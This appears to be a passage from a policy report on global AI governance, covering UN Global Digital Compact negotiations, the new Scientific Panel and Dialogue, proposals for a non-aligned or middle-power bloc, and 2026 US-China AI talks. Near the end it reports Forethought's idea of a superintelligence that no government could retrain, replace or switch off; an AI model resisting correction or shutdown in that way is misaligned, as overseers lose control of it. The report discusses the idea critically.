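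The outcome of the summit was so uncertain that Guterres arrived with three speeches: one for approval of the Pact, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. When the Pact passed, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflict, saw some good ideas in it. But he told AFP, in a report carried by the Kyiv Post, that it was not the "revolutionary document" Guterres had wanted.

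### How negotiators cut the AI proposals

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the drafting of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The first draft, from April 2024, contained several proposals that dealt directly with the risks of AI, but most of them were gone by July. The table compares that draft with the *Global Digital Compact* draft of May, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) of 11 July, and the final wording in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU.

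| Subject | April | May | July | Adopted in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, and early warning "as necessary" | Reports at no set interval, plus work on common ways to assess AI and reduce its risks | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities | As in July |
| Meetings | Yearly dialogue that includes government AI safety institutes and promotes standards from the AI summits | Yearly contact group of officials responsible for AI safety | Dialogue among governments and all other interested groups | As in July |
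| Money | $100 million fund | $100 million fund | Request for "innovative financing options" | Request for voluntary financing options |

The lost early-warning role would have mattered most for frontier AI, where capabilities can change within months, because it would have given the panel a reason to speak up between its regular reports. The May draft still gave the panel some technical work, such as agreed definitions and methods of assessment, but negotiators removed this in June. They also replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding", as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) records. Under the new wording, the panel could promote understanding without stating what most experts agree on.

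The plan for meetings changed twice. The April draft would have connected the UN to the summits that began at Bletchley. The May draft moved closer to a working group of safety officials, which critics said would exclude everyone else. AUDRi, a digital rights campaign, complained in its *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* that the group would "largely be a member-state affair". Few governments had such officials to send. The advisory body named only six countries and the EU as having set up AI safety institutes or similar offices, and Singapore was the only NAM member among them. A dialogue open to all suited the majority better, although it meant including many participants with no experience of testing advanced models.

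Proposed funding for developing countries shrank as well. The first two drafts included a request for $100 million from voluntary donors, well below the $350 million to $1 billion a year that the advisory body estimated it would take to close the worst gaps in AI capacity. In the end, governments only asked Guterres to propose ways of raising voluntary money.

The drafters also weakened their description of the UN's role in AI governance, from "central" in April to "important" in July. Even then, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), more than ten states objected during a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline.

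### Why the Compact leaves out military AI

The April draft used the word "non-military" once, to describe the safety standards that the dialogue would promote. More such references appeared in June. The paragraph stating the Compact's overall goal still had no such limit in the version of 26 June, but it did in the version of 11 July. The adopted *Global Digital Compact* therefore sets out what governments will do "in the non-military domain".

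The drafts don't show who asked for this limit. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, says states clashed over military use of technology, among other subjects. The limit had practical advantages, since governments already had separate talks on autonomous weapons and the Compact needed everyone's consent. But AI in armed conflict was one of the subjects the advisory body had accused the small groups of neglecting, and the UN's main text on AI now left it out too.

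The Pact itself does cover weapons, in its chapter on peace and security. In Action 27, governments agreed to press on with existing talks on lethal autonomous weapons, aiming to produce an instrument, and to keep assessing the risks of military AI. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had proposed a 2026 deadline for a treaty, but governments did not adopt it. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, repeated the appeal after the summit. According to the advisory body, 120 states already supported a treaty.

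That December the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The resolution covers only military AI, which the Compact excludes.

This division leaves more of the frontier problem with the Compact than one might expect, because a commercial model is a civilian product even if it helps a terrorist make a pathogen or its developer can no longer control it. Secret government projects and arms races between militaries fall outside the Compact. But a company may sell the same model to civilian and military customers, in which case neither text covers all of the model's uses.

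### The African motion

The Pact nearly failed on the morning of its adoption. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, complained that governments had not agreed on the text by consensus, as the Assembly had required in 2022. He asked for a postponement or, failing that, an amendment barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". According to the United Nations (2024), the amendment would also have put talks between governments first, at the expense of civil society and companies. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria sponsored it with Russia.

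The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the UN's African Group, replied with a motion to take no action, a procedure for setting a proposal aside without voting on its content. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. The votes against the motion came from Russia, the amendment's five other sponsors, and Sudan. China abstained, but the next day its foreign ministry welcomed the Compact and called the UN "the main channel" for digital governance. Russia's state news agency TASS reported that Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact.

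The African motion probably didn't change the result, since the 143 governments that refused even to consider the amendment were unlikely to adopt it. But it meant that Russia lost to an African motion, which was harder to dismiss than a Western one because Moscow presents itself at the UN as a defender of the Global South against the West. The Irish Times' *Russia plays champion of the Global South in battling ‘collective West’* (2024) judged that Russia had overestimated its influence in the Global South.

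The NAM was less united. Of the 22 states that opposed the motion or abstained, 18 are NAM members, among them Cuba, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. At least 74 NAM members must have voted in favour, even if all 28 states that didn't vote belong to the movement. The African Group was also divided, with Algeria abstaining and Sudan voting against, but it still acted. Because the African Group can act for its majority on the day, it has an advantage over the NAM, which must first consult 121 governments.

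The vote is weaker evidence about AI, because the dispute was over sovereignty and procedure in the whole Pact. African governments had many reasons to save it, including its passages on development finance and Security Council reform, and the AI provisions were part of the package they protected. The vote does not show whether they could have put an early-warning role back into that package.

### From the Compact to the Panel and the Dialogue

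In the Compact, states promised to create two bodies but did not say how they would work. Spain and Costa Rica led negotiations on this from January to August 2025. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August.

The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not for their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs if they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

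Their task is to analyse existing research. The resolution gives them no right to test models or to demand information from companies. They therefore depend on what developers, government testers and outside researchers publish or choose to share about frontier AI.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside other UN events and alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, scientists and campaigners discuss seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, human rights, capacity building and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. UN Geneva said in September 2025 that the meeting would also be used to share "significant AI incidents", as the advisory body had recommended, but the resolution does not mention incidents.

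The negotiators weakened or narrowed several points along the way:

- **Choice of experts.** In May 2025 the plan was for a 20-member committee to appoint the Panel, with half its members elected by states and half chosen by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) (CADE is a civil society project on digital policy). The final resolution has the Secretary-General propose all 40 names and the Assembly appoint them.
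- **Further agreements.** The June draft provided for consultations on a new resolution about AI governance. By July this had become negotiations on a declaration, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains. In the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue only hold consultations on "common understandings".
- **Military AI.** A draft that the United Nations issued in early June 2025 merely recalled that the Compact was non-military. The United Nations draft of 24 June limited the resolution itself to civilian AI, and the United Nations draft of 17 July applied the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

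The last change goes further than the Compact's wording because it also restricts the experts. They can assess whether a commercial model could help someone make a weapon, but they have no mandate to study how armed forces use AI.

Both bodies are also short of secure funding. The UN Secretariat supports them from existing resources, and the resolution invites governments, companies and foundations to give more, provided they disclose their contributions. The Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. By then the Panel will have had time to produce perhaps two annual reports.

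Each side could claim something from the compromise. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up its main demands for capacity building and a real part in decisions. The EU had pressed for the scientists' independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments. The official account is in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

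The United States let the resolution pass but objected when the Assembly appointed the experts. According to The Republic, the US delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," referring to bodies under authoritarian influence. The objection is a serious problem for the argument about compliance, since most leading frontier developers are American.

### Whether the summit discussed AI risk

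Guterres told the summit that the Pact contained the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI. The speakers who followed said little about those risks. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) summarises the opening day, when more than a hundred senior representatives spoke. Malawi favoured a global framework for the safe use of AI, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, raised its use in the command of nuclear weapons. The Comoros wanted the benefits of AI to be shared. Most of the other speeches in the summary were about poverty, debt, climate, wars and the Security Council. The summary leaves things out, but it would probably have included a serious debate about advanced AI.

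In the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, governments also did not name loss of control or say which AI systems worried them. They called nuclear war a possible "existential threat to humanity", but on emerging technologies they wrote only of "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known".

The summit created forums for discussing AI risk but hardly discussed the risks themselves. Diplomats came closest to a debate between April and July 2024, when they argued over early warning and safety officials, and those who wanted a stronger UN role mostly lost. It was still reasonable to agree first on who should assess the evidence, because governments did not yet share a view of the danger. The Panel's mandate covers the "risks" of civilian AI without listing them, so its experts can take up those the summit passed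 over.

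## The case for a non-aligned bloc on AI

If developers lose control of an advanced AI system, people in a country without a frontier AI company, such as Kenya, will be as exposed as people in California. If the United States or China wins the AI race, it will probably gain most of the wealth and power, and other countries will depend on its goodwill. Many governments do not trust either country enough to accept this. Supporters of a non-aligned bloc conclude that these governments share an interest in slowing the race and securing part of the benefits, and that they would bargain better together than alone. The bloc's members could also agree on a position without the United States or China present, which is impossible at the UN.

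The case for a non-aligned bloc starts from a common complaint, made by Vashistha (2026) in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, that countries other than the US and China have little say over AI. The conclusion that they should form a bloc is easier to dispute. Companies in whichever country wins the race would still sell to everyone else, so a government that expects AI to bring mostly growth has good reason to stay friendly with both sides and buy from the better one. The case for restraint depends on taking the danger of catastrophe seriously.

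Such a bloc could take three forms. The existing Non-Aligned Movement could take up AI, or states could form a new group like it. Alternatively, middle powers (states other than the United States and China that have diplomatic or economic weight) could sign a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything).

### What Southern countries could do about catastrophic risk

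Most work on preventing an AI catastrophe concentrates on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that this is a mistake. The three researchers, from the ILINA Program in Nairobi, take it as plausible that AI could cause a global catastrophe if it outperforms the best humans, carries out its own plans and understands its strategic position. They give four ways in which countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect the outcome:

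- They may host the supercomputers or data centres on which developers train such a system.
- They may supply the workers who rate a model's answers during training, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- Their own programmers may take an openly released model and train it further into something more dangerous.
- They may shape international rules, as they have in earlier negotiations.

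The points about data centres, ratings and open models hold only if developers keep working in the same ways and places. A developer that India turned away could rent a data centre elsewhere, and AI systems can do some of the rating. These points also concern what one country can regulate at home, so they do little to support the case for a bloc unless several countries act at once.

The point about international rules supports a bloc more directly. Developing countries influenced patent talks by arguing that public health came first, and climate talks by arguing that cutting carbon would hold back their growth. But Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if the same governments decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. The governments would then use their negotiating skill to oppose limits on it.

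*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six harms that AI could cause: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorships, mass manipulation, the further subordination of Southern cultures, and systems that act against human values, possibly to the point of human extinction. The economic argument is the most developed. Poorer countries have long competed on cheap labour. If AI can do customer service and, later, factory work, companies in rich countries can bring those jobs home and automate them, and most of the gains go to the countries that own the AI.

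Only the last of the six harms requires believing that AI could escape human control, so this list may persuade ministers who find extinction far-fetched. It also points to a difficulty for any bloc, which is that the countries best placed to influence AI are often not the ones with the most to lose. In 2023 Singapore was one of the two leading examples of a Southern country with influence, but the 2024 paper leaves it out of the Global South.

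### What Southern campaigners asked for in 2026

Campaign groups in the Global South base their case on economic domination. Two of their networks are the Global Digital Justice Forum, with 45 member organisations, and the Global South Alliance, with 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). In July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the two networks wrote in a joint statement that AI development "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They argued that the South supplies cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water, while a handful of American and Chinese companies keep the profits and the control.

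CIPESA (2026), a digital policy group for East and Southern Africa, published the full text. The networks made five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", and respect for the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete
- international funding for AI infrastructure in the South, on the principle from climate law that all states share a duty but rich ones owe more
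- a binding UN treaty on multinational companies, and a global moratorium on the sale and use of systems that threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and AI-driven autonomous weapons
- rules on cross-border data that leave developing countries room for their own policies
- a public computing facility, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, open to researchers from developing countries

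The statement does not mention loss of control or extinction, but the Forum does use the language of non-alignment. Its member APC published an earlier call to action for a just economic order based on "digital non-alignment".

The campaigners and Abungu's groups agree that a few companies in two countries have too much power, and both want governments to act before the harm is certain. In May the Global South Alliance asked for red lines on developing AI as well as deploying it, according to Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026). A limit on development could cover a model that its makers cannot control, even if they never sell it. But according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the Alliance wanted red lines for uses that conflict with human rights, democracy and the well-being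 of society, so someone would have to persuade it to add dangerous training runs.

The two agendas conflict over computing power. The campaigners want much more of it in developing countries, while people worried about catastrophe usually want fewer places where anyone can train a very powerful model. A shared public facility could satisfy both if it were open to inspection and stayed below an agreed size. The climate principle is harder to apply. Rich countries can reasonably pay more, but if poor countries also got a looser limit on dangerous training, developers would have a reason to move there.

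### Using the Non-Aligned Movement itself

The simplest plan is to use the existing Non-Aligned Movement (NAM). Uganda, as chair, could put frontier AI on the agenda. The ambassadors in the NAM's Coordinating Bureau would negotiate a common position, and members would then argue and vote for it at the UN. The 120 NAM members with a UN vote are a simple majority of the General Assembly, but nine short of the 129 votes needed for a two-thirds majority when every country votes.

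This plan assumes that the members want the same thing from AI and care enough to vote for it together, which their record gives some reason to doubt. They split over the African motion on the Pact for the Future, and their interests in AI range from those of Gulf investors to those of countries with unreliable electricity.

Supporters could reply that the NAM has campaigned for nuclear disarmament for decades, even though its members India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons. So the movement can agree on a text despite deep differences. But the same history suggests that its texts do not restrain members with a strong reason to ignore them.

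### A new bloc for independence

The idea of a new bloc became more urgent after the US order to Anthropic in June 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals from the two models, even those living in the United States or working for the company (Fortune, 2026), so Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

The economists Garcia-Herrero and Dutta, in *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*, responded that other countries must cooperate because none can rival the United States or China alone. Their essay first appeared in Nikkei Asia, a Japanese news magazine; Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of the same title dates it to 27 June 2026. They gave more detail in ThePrint's *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026) and in a longer paper, *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026). Between them, the two pieces name these members:

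| Member | Main contribution | In the NAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing | No |
| South Korea | Memory chips and computing power | No |
| European Union | Regulation and basic research | No |
| Japan | Rules for moving data across borders | No |
| Gulf states | Energy | Yes |
| India | Engineers, data and large public digital services | Yes |
| Indonesia | A large consumer market | Yes |
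| Brazil | A large consumer market | Observer |

Despite the essay's title, the proposed bloc would be very different from the NAM. Taiwan's membership would be awkward, since neither India nor Indonesia recognises it as a state and China would object to any pact that did.

The members would first agree on common rules and then buy and run computing power together, as European countries do through the EuroHPC programme. If a foreign supplier cut them off, they would move essential services to the shared machines. They would also use their combined market to set terms for American and Chinese companies, much as the EU did with data protection. García-Herrero and Dutta expect the group's output to exceed that of the United States, though most of it would come from Europe.

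The plan depends most on members continuing to share. A country that has built enough computing capacity for itself could stop contributing and still benefit from the others' bargaining power. García-Herrero and Dutta suggest binding commitments and published measures of compliance, but they call the problem an open question. They also concede that Airbus, their main example of successful specialisation among countries, is not typical of such projects.

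Critics can object that a bloc of dependent countries would only spread the dependence among its members. India's national AI programme has more than 34,000 processors, all of them imported. García-Herrero and Dutta reply that shared computing would make dependence reversible, though it would not end it. They compare shared computing to a spare wheel, because a government that can keep its hospitals and tax offices running has time to negotiate.

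The reply works better for models than for chips. A supplier can withdraw a model in minutes, but chips already installed keep working, and controls on new ones take months to have an effect. The backup would be small, however. By the 2025 figures in their paper, the United States had about 75 per cent of measured computing performance in AI clusters and China about 14 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. That may be enough for a short interruption like the June controls, which Washington relaxed after about two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary credited talks with Anthropic for the change.

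*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, proposes that mid-sized economies pool enough computing power to build competitive frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole industry, so they should build enough capacity to keep their choices open. Martin Tisné's plan, in Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), relies on shared open models that anyone can use and modify. It assumes that models are becoming interchangeable for most public purposes, although Tisné grants that important differences remain at the frontier.

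These plans could make a country more independent without making anyone safer. A new group of frontier developers would add another competitor to the race, and Abungu, Malonza and Adan feared that someone might train powerful open models into something dangerous.

Likely members are also moving closer to the United States. In June 2026 EU ambassadors authorised the European Commission to join Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, according to The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*. India has joined, according to NE Herald's *Ind.AI*. The Commission says membership is compatible with technological sovereignty. García-Herrero and Dutta would probably agree, since they favour continuing to buy American and Chinese technology. But a government that values its place in Pax Silica may hesitate to bargain hard with the United States.

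The comparison with the Cold War has limits too. A newly independent state in 1961 could refuse a military alliance and still run its own schools and banks. Tuhu Nugraha argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Digital Cold War* (2026) that a country today can be neutral in its diplomacy while its public services depend on one foreign supplier. That supplier is often American. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an estimate by RAND, a US think tank, that American models drew 93 per cent of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025, against about 6 per cent for Chinese ones.

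Nugraha proposes making non-alignment more practical. Governments would map which foreign systems they rely on, train regulators to understand them, and bargain jointly over audits, data and the freedom to change supplier. Nugraha admits that the Global South is too divided for full political unity and would start from these shared weaknesses.

Individual countries may still prefer to play the two powers off against each other. Kazakhstan, an observer in the NAM, benefits from both American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026). Joining a bloc would make it safer, but it would have to give up some of those private deals.

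A new bloc could also seek international control of AI instead of its own supply. Diplomats from countries without frontier developers would draft a plan for a pause, or for an international institution to build and govern the most advanced systems. More countries would join as AI grew more alarming, and the bloc would move from argument to sanctions until the United States and China accepted inspections. A common objection to a pause in the United States is that China would race ahead. Making the demand of both countries at once weakens that objection, but the plan assumes that outsiders have something both powers need badly enough to give up their lead.

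### A treaty against superintelligence

Proponents of the middle-power treaty want middle powers to apply enough pressure to deter anyone from continuing the AI race. They argue that a middle power can neither win the race nor stop it alone. It could ally with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence afterwards, but an alliance would not protect it if the AI escaped control.

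The treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both tests. The NAM would easily meet the population test but probably fall short on output at market exchange rates. Until the treaty took effect, governments could show they were willing to act, without bearing the full burden or immediately provoking a superpower.

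Once in force, it would work like this:

1. Members stop dangerous AI research at home and accept inspections.
2. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a country outside the inspection system crosses a line named in advance, all members impose the matching penalty together. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation.
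4. In the most extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As more countries join, staying out costs more, until one superpower joins to put pressure on the other and the last holdouts follow.

The middle-power treaty could take its inspection rules from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China lead the coalition, but the middle-power treaty would begin without them.

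That change makes the treaty depend on what its members can withhold. MIRI argues that a partial coalition can work if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers control some of these. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, the Dutch company ASML makes over 95 per cent of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 70 per cent of the contract chipmaking market. The Netherlands and Taiwan would therefore matter more than dozens of other signatories. Neither belongs to the NAM, and both rely on the United States for their defence.

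Members would also have to give up much of what the independence bloc hopes to secure, because restrictions on AI services from non-members would cover American models. Poor countries that had not joined would find it harder to buy the computing equipment that Southern campaigners want. Proponents reply that these restrictions would encourage countries to join. In the NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Alex Capri also looks to middle powers for safety rules but expects them to work closely with Silicon Valley companies, which would be difficult during an embargo.

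The self-defence clause is the most dangerous part. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but under this clause members might claim it against AI research in a country with nuclear weapons. The proponents acknowledge that this departs from established custom, but argue that whoever first automates AI research fully will gain a lead that nobody can close. If they are wrong, members could risk a war to prevent a temporary advantage. Sanctions may also fail just when a permanent lead is within reach, because a government that believes superintelligence is close might accept enormous temporary losses to get it. The proponents therefore want countries to sign early, which means asking governments to accept the burdens before most of them are convinced of the danger.

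## The case that the United States and China will decide

Some analysts think the large forums matter little because the United States and China will decide how companies develop the most capable AI systems, whatever 193 governments agree. A treaty among countries that do not build frontier AI helps only if it changes what happens in the two countries that do, and these analysts doubt that any such treaty could.

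Frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China. The strongest models of late 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best openly released ones come from China. According to García-Herrero and Dutta's figures for 2025, the two countries together had about 89 per cent of measured computing performance in AI clusters, and the United States had more than five times China's share.

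These figures show that the United States and China could set the rules for frontier AI. The best evidence of whether they will comes from the talks the two governments held in autumn 2026.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, a commentary for the think tank CEPA, predicted little agreement between the United States and China. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these later talks their first AI dialogue.

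The visit ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The White House announced an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical and appears seventh on a list of eight.

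The texts use different names for the technology. Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

A more serious problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody knew which events would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

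Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a more ambitious dialogue on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. This dialogue would include the Chinese government, the only one with real power over Chinese developers, whereas the G7's reporting scheme cannot. But Bessent described only what the US side expected, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

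### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of the promise. The first would have humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second would keep AI from acting alone in "major military actions". A single drone choosing a target would probably fall under only the first.

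Xi proposed that the United States and China coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention military AI or report that Trump accepted the proposal. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

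| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In a published list of results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, on both sides |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, on both sides |
| Comparing tests of models before release | Expected by Bessent | Not mentioned | No |
| Humans involved in major military action (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned | No |

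Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military promise would work. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report mentions whether the dialogue had held its November session. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

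The two powers have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit anything. Supporters of the two-power view can reply that wider forums have not limited frontier AI either, and that an earlier episode shows why the United States and China matter more. In September 2024 a summit on military AI in Seoul, attended by nearly 100 countries, adopted a non-binding text calling for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to Fortune (2024). Two months later Xi affirmed the same principle with President Joe Biden, according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

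The episode is suggestive, but China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text. Direct talks were also slow. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, says the understanding with Biden took "a year of grinding diplomacy". It covered only one principle, and a limit on developing frontier models would require both countries to give up far more.

### Leicht's advice to safety advocates

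If the United States and China will decide, everyone else has to work out what to do in the meantime. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that people who campaign for safer AI in middle powers should stop trying to change how American and Chinese companies develop their models, and should instead help their own countries cope with the results.

Leicht's main premise is that outsiders cannot constrain frontier developers for long. A company that finds the EU's AI Act too burdensome can ask the US government for help, and European governments fear retaliation. The UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. Leicht adds that foreign rules work best when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly, as happened with EU data protection law, but AI now gets too much attention for that.

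In 2026 the United States pressed the G20 not to create new bodies to oversee AI, which fits this premise. The point about Europe is still a forecast. Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI a "very effective" tool, and doubts only that the EU would enforce it once it seriously hurt a developer.

Leicht also argues that trying does harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import and governments in middle powers distrust advisers who want to use the country's limited influence on a global mission. Leicht calls a treaty of middle powers against superintelligence "an outright impossible sell", because each member would gain so much by defecting. But the harm to the movement's reputation is hard to measure, since politicians who dislike regulation would probably oppose it wherever it came from.

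The positive half of the argument is that middle powers have urgent problems of their own:

- Criminals may use AI against rich populations whose governments have not prepared. A government that cannot regulate the models has more reason to pay for defences.
- If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, the workers' own government may be unable to tax and redistribute it.
- Countries that get AI badly wrong may start wars or disrupt supply chains, which would make the development of superintelligence more dangerous for everyone.

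This advice suits people who worry mainly about misuse and lost jobs. Better defences would help against a gang that uses AI to attack hospitals, but they might do little against a system far more capable than its makers. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger could accept that outside pressure is unlikely to work and still prefer it.

Leicht accepts that middle powers with a large part in chip production have "real leverage", although using it would be "economically suicidal". He also accepts that a middle power that had grown strong by pursuing its own interests might later affect AI development. His case against pressure is therefore mostly about the harm it would do today to the countries applying it, which could look different after a serious accident.

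### Forethought's plan for keeping access

In an essay, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks how democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could avoid becoming powerless. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce as much as 99 per cent of the world's output. It advises middle powers to help the United States beat China rather than try to catch up, and to insist in return on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American firms.

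Access might be enough if two conditions hold. AI companies would have to keep only a small share of the value their models create, perhaps because they undercut each other on price. And most of what AI needs to be useful, such as factories, skilled people and trusted brands, would have to stay outside the United States. Much of the gain would then go to other countries. The first condition is less likely to hold, because it fails if one company pulls far ahead or the US government limits sales abroad.

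Forethought suggests several ways countries could secure access. They could host data centres in exchange for guarantees, invest in the AI companies, use the companies' products so widely that cutting off access would be costly, and support American foreign policy. As a last resort, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

Events in 2026 count against the guarantees. A data centre in Britain would not have kept Anthropic's two suspended models running in June, because the US order applied to the company wherever its data centres were. A reader of the essay proposed a harsher option, that Britain take over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, since both are registered in Britain. But this would give Britain staff and offices, not Google's data centres in America.

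Threatening to side with China has problems too. Taiwan could hardly do so, and Japan and South Korea depend on American troops. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, which would make it a poor substitute supplier of AI, although it would also pay well for chips from these three if it were short of them. A milder alternative is to use China's open-source AI, which Roytburg reports Beijing is using to court other countries. A government can keep running a downloaded model whatever Washington does, but the model would be weaker.

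The plan also depends on a close race, because the more confident Washington is of winning, the less it needs to offer its allies in return for help. Forethought writes that superintelligence will "likely" come from American companies, but also that it is "genuinely unclear" which country will build it first.

If access fails, the essay proposes a second stage in which middle powers demand that superintelligence be built to refuse orders to attack or dominate them. The promise would bind only if no American government could retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. Forethought admits that this arrangement might seem "insane" to Americans, and that checking it would be like predicting the winner of a civil war. The arrangement would also conflict with what most people mean by human control of AI. The essay also acknowledges risks in its broader aim. More centres of power could lead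 to more wars and a more reckless race, and alerting middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its arrival.

### What a deal between two powers would need from others

If the United States and China went further and agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, they would still need other countries for at least part of the work of verifying compliance. The sales records of ASML and TSMC, for example, would show where much of the world's new computing power was going. If neither power let the other's inspectors into its data centres, both might accept inspectors from a third country. Nothing agreed in 2026 requires verification, so they do not need this help yet.

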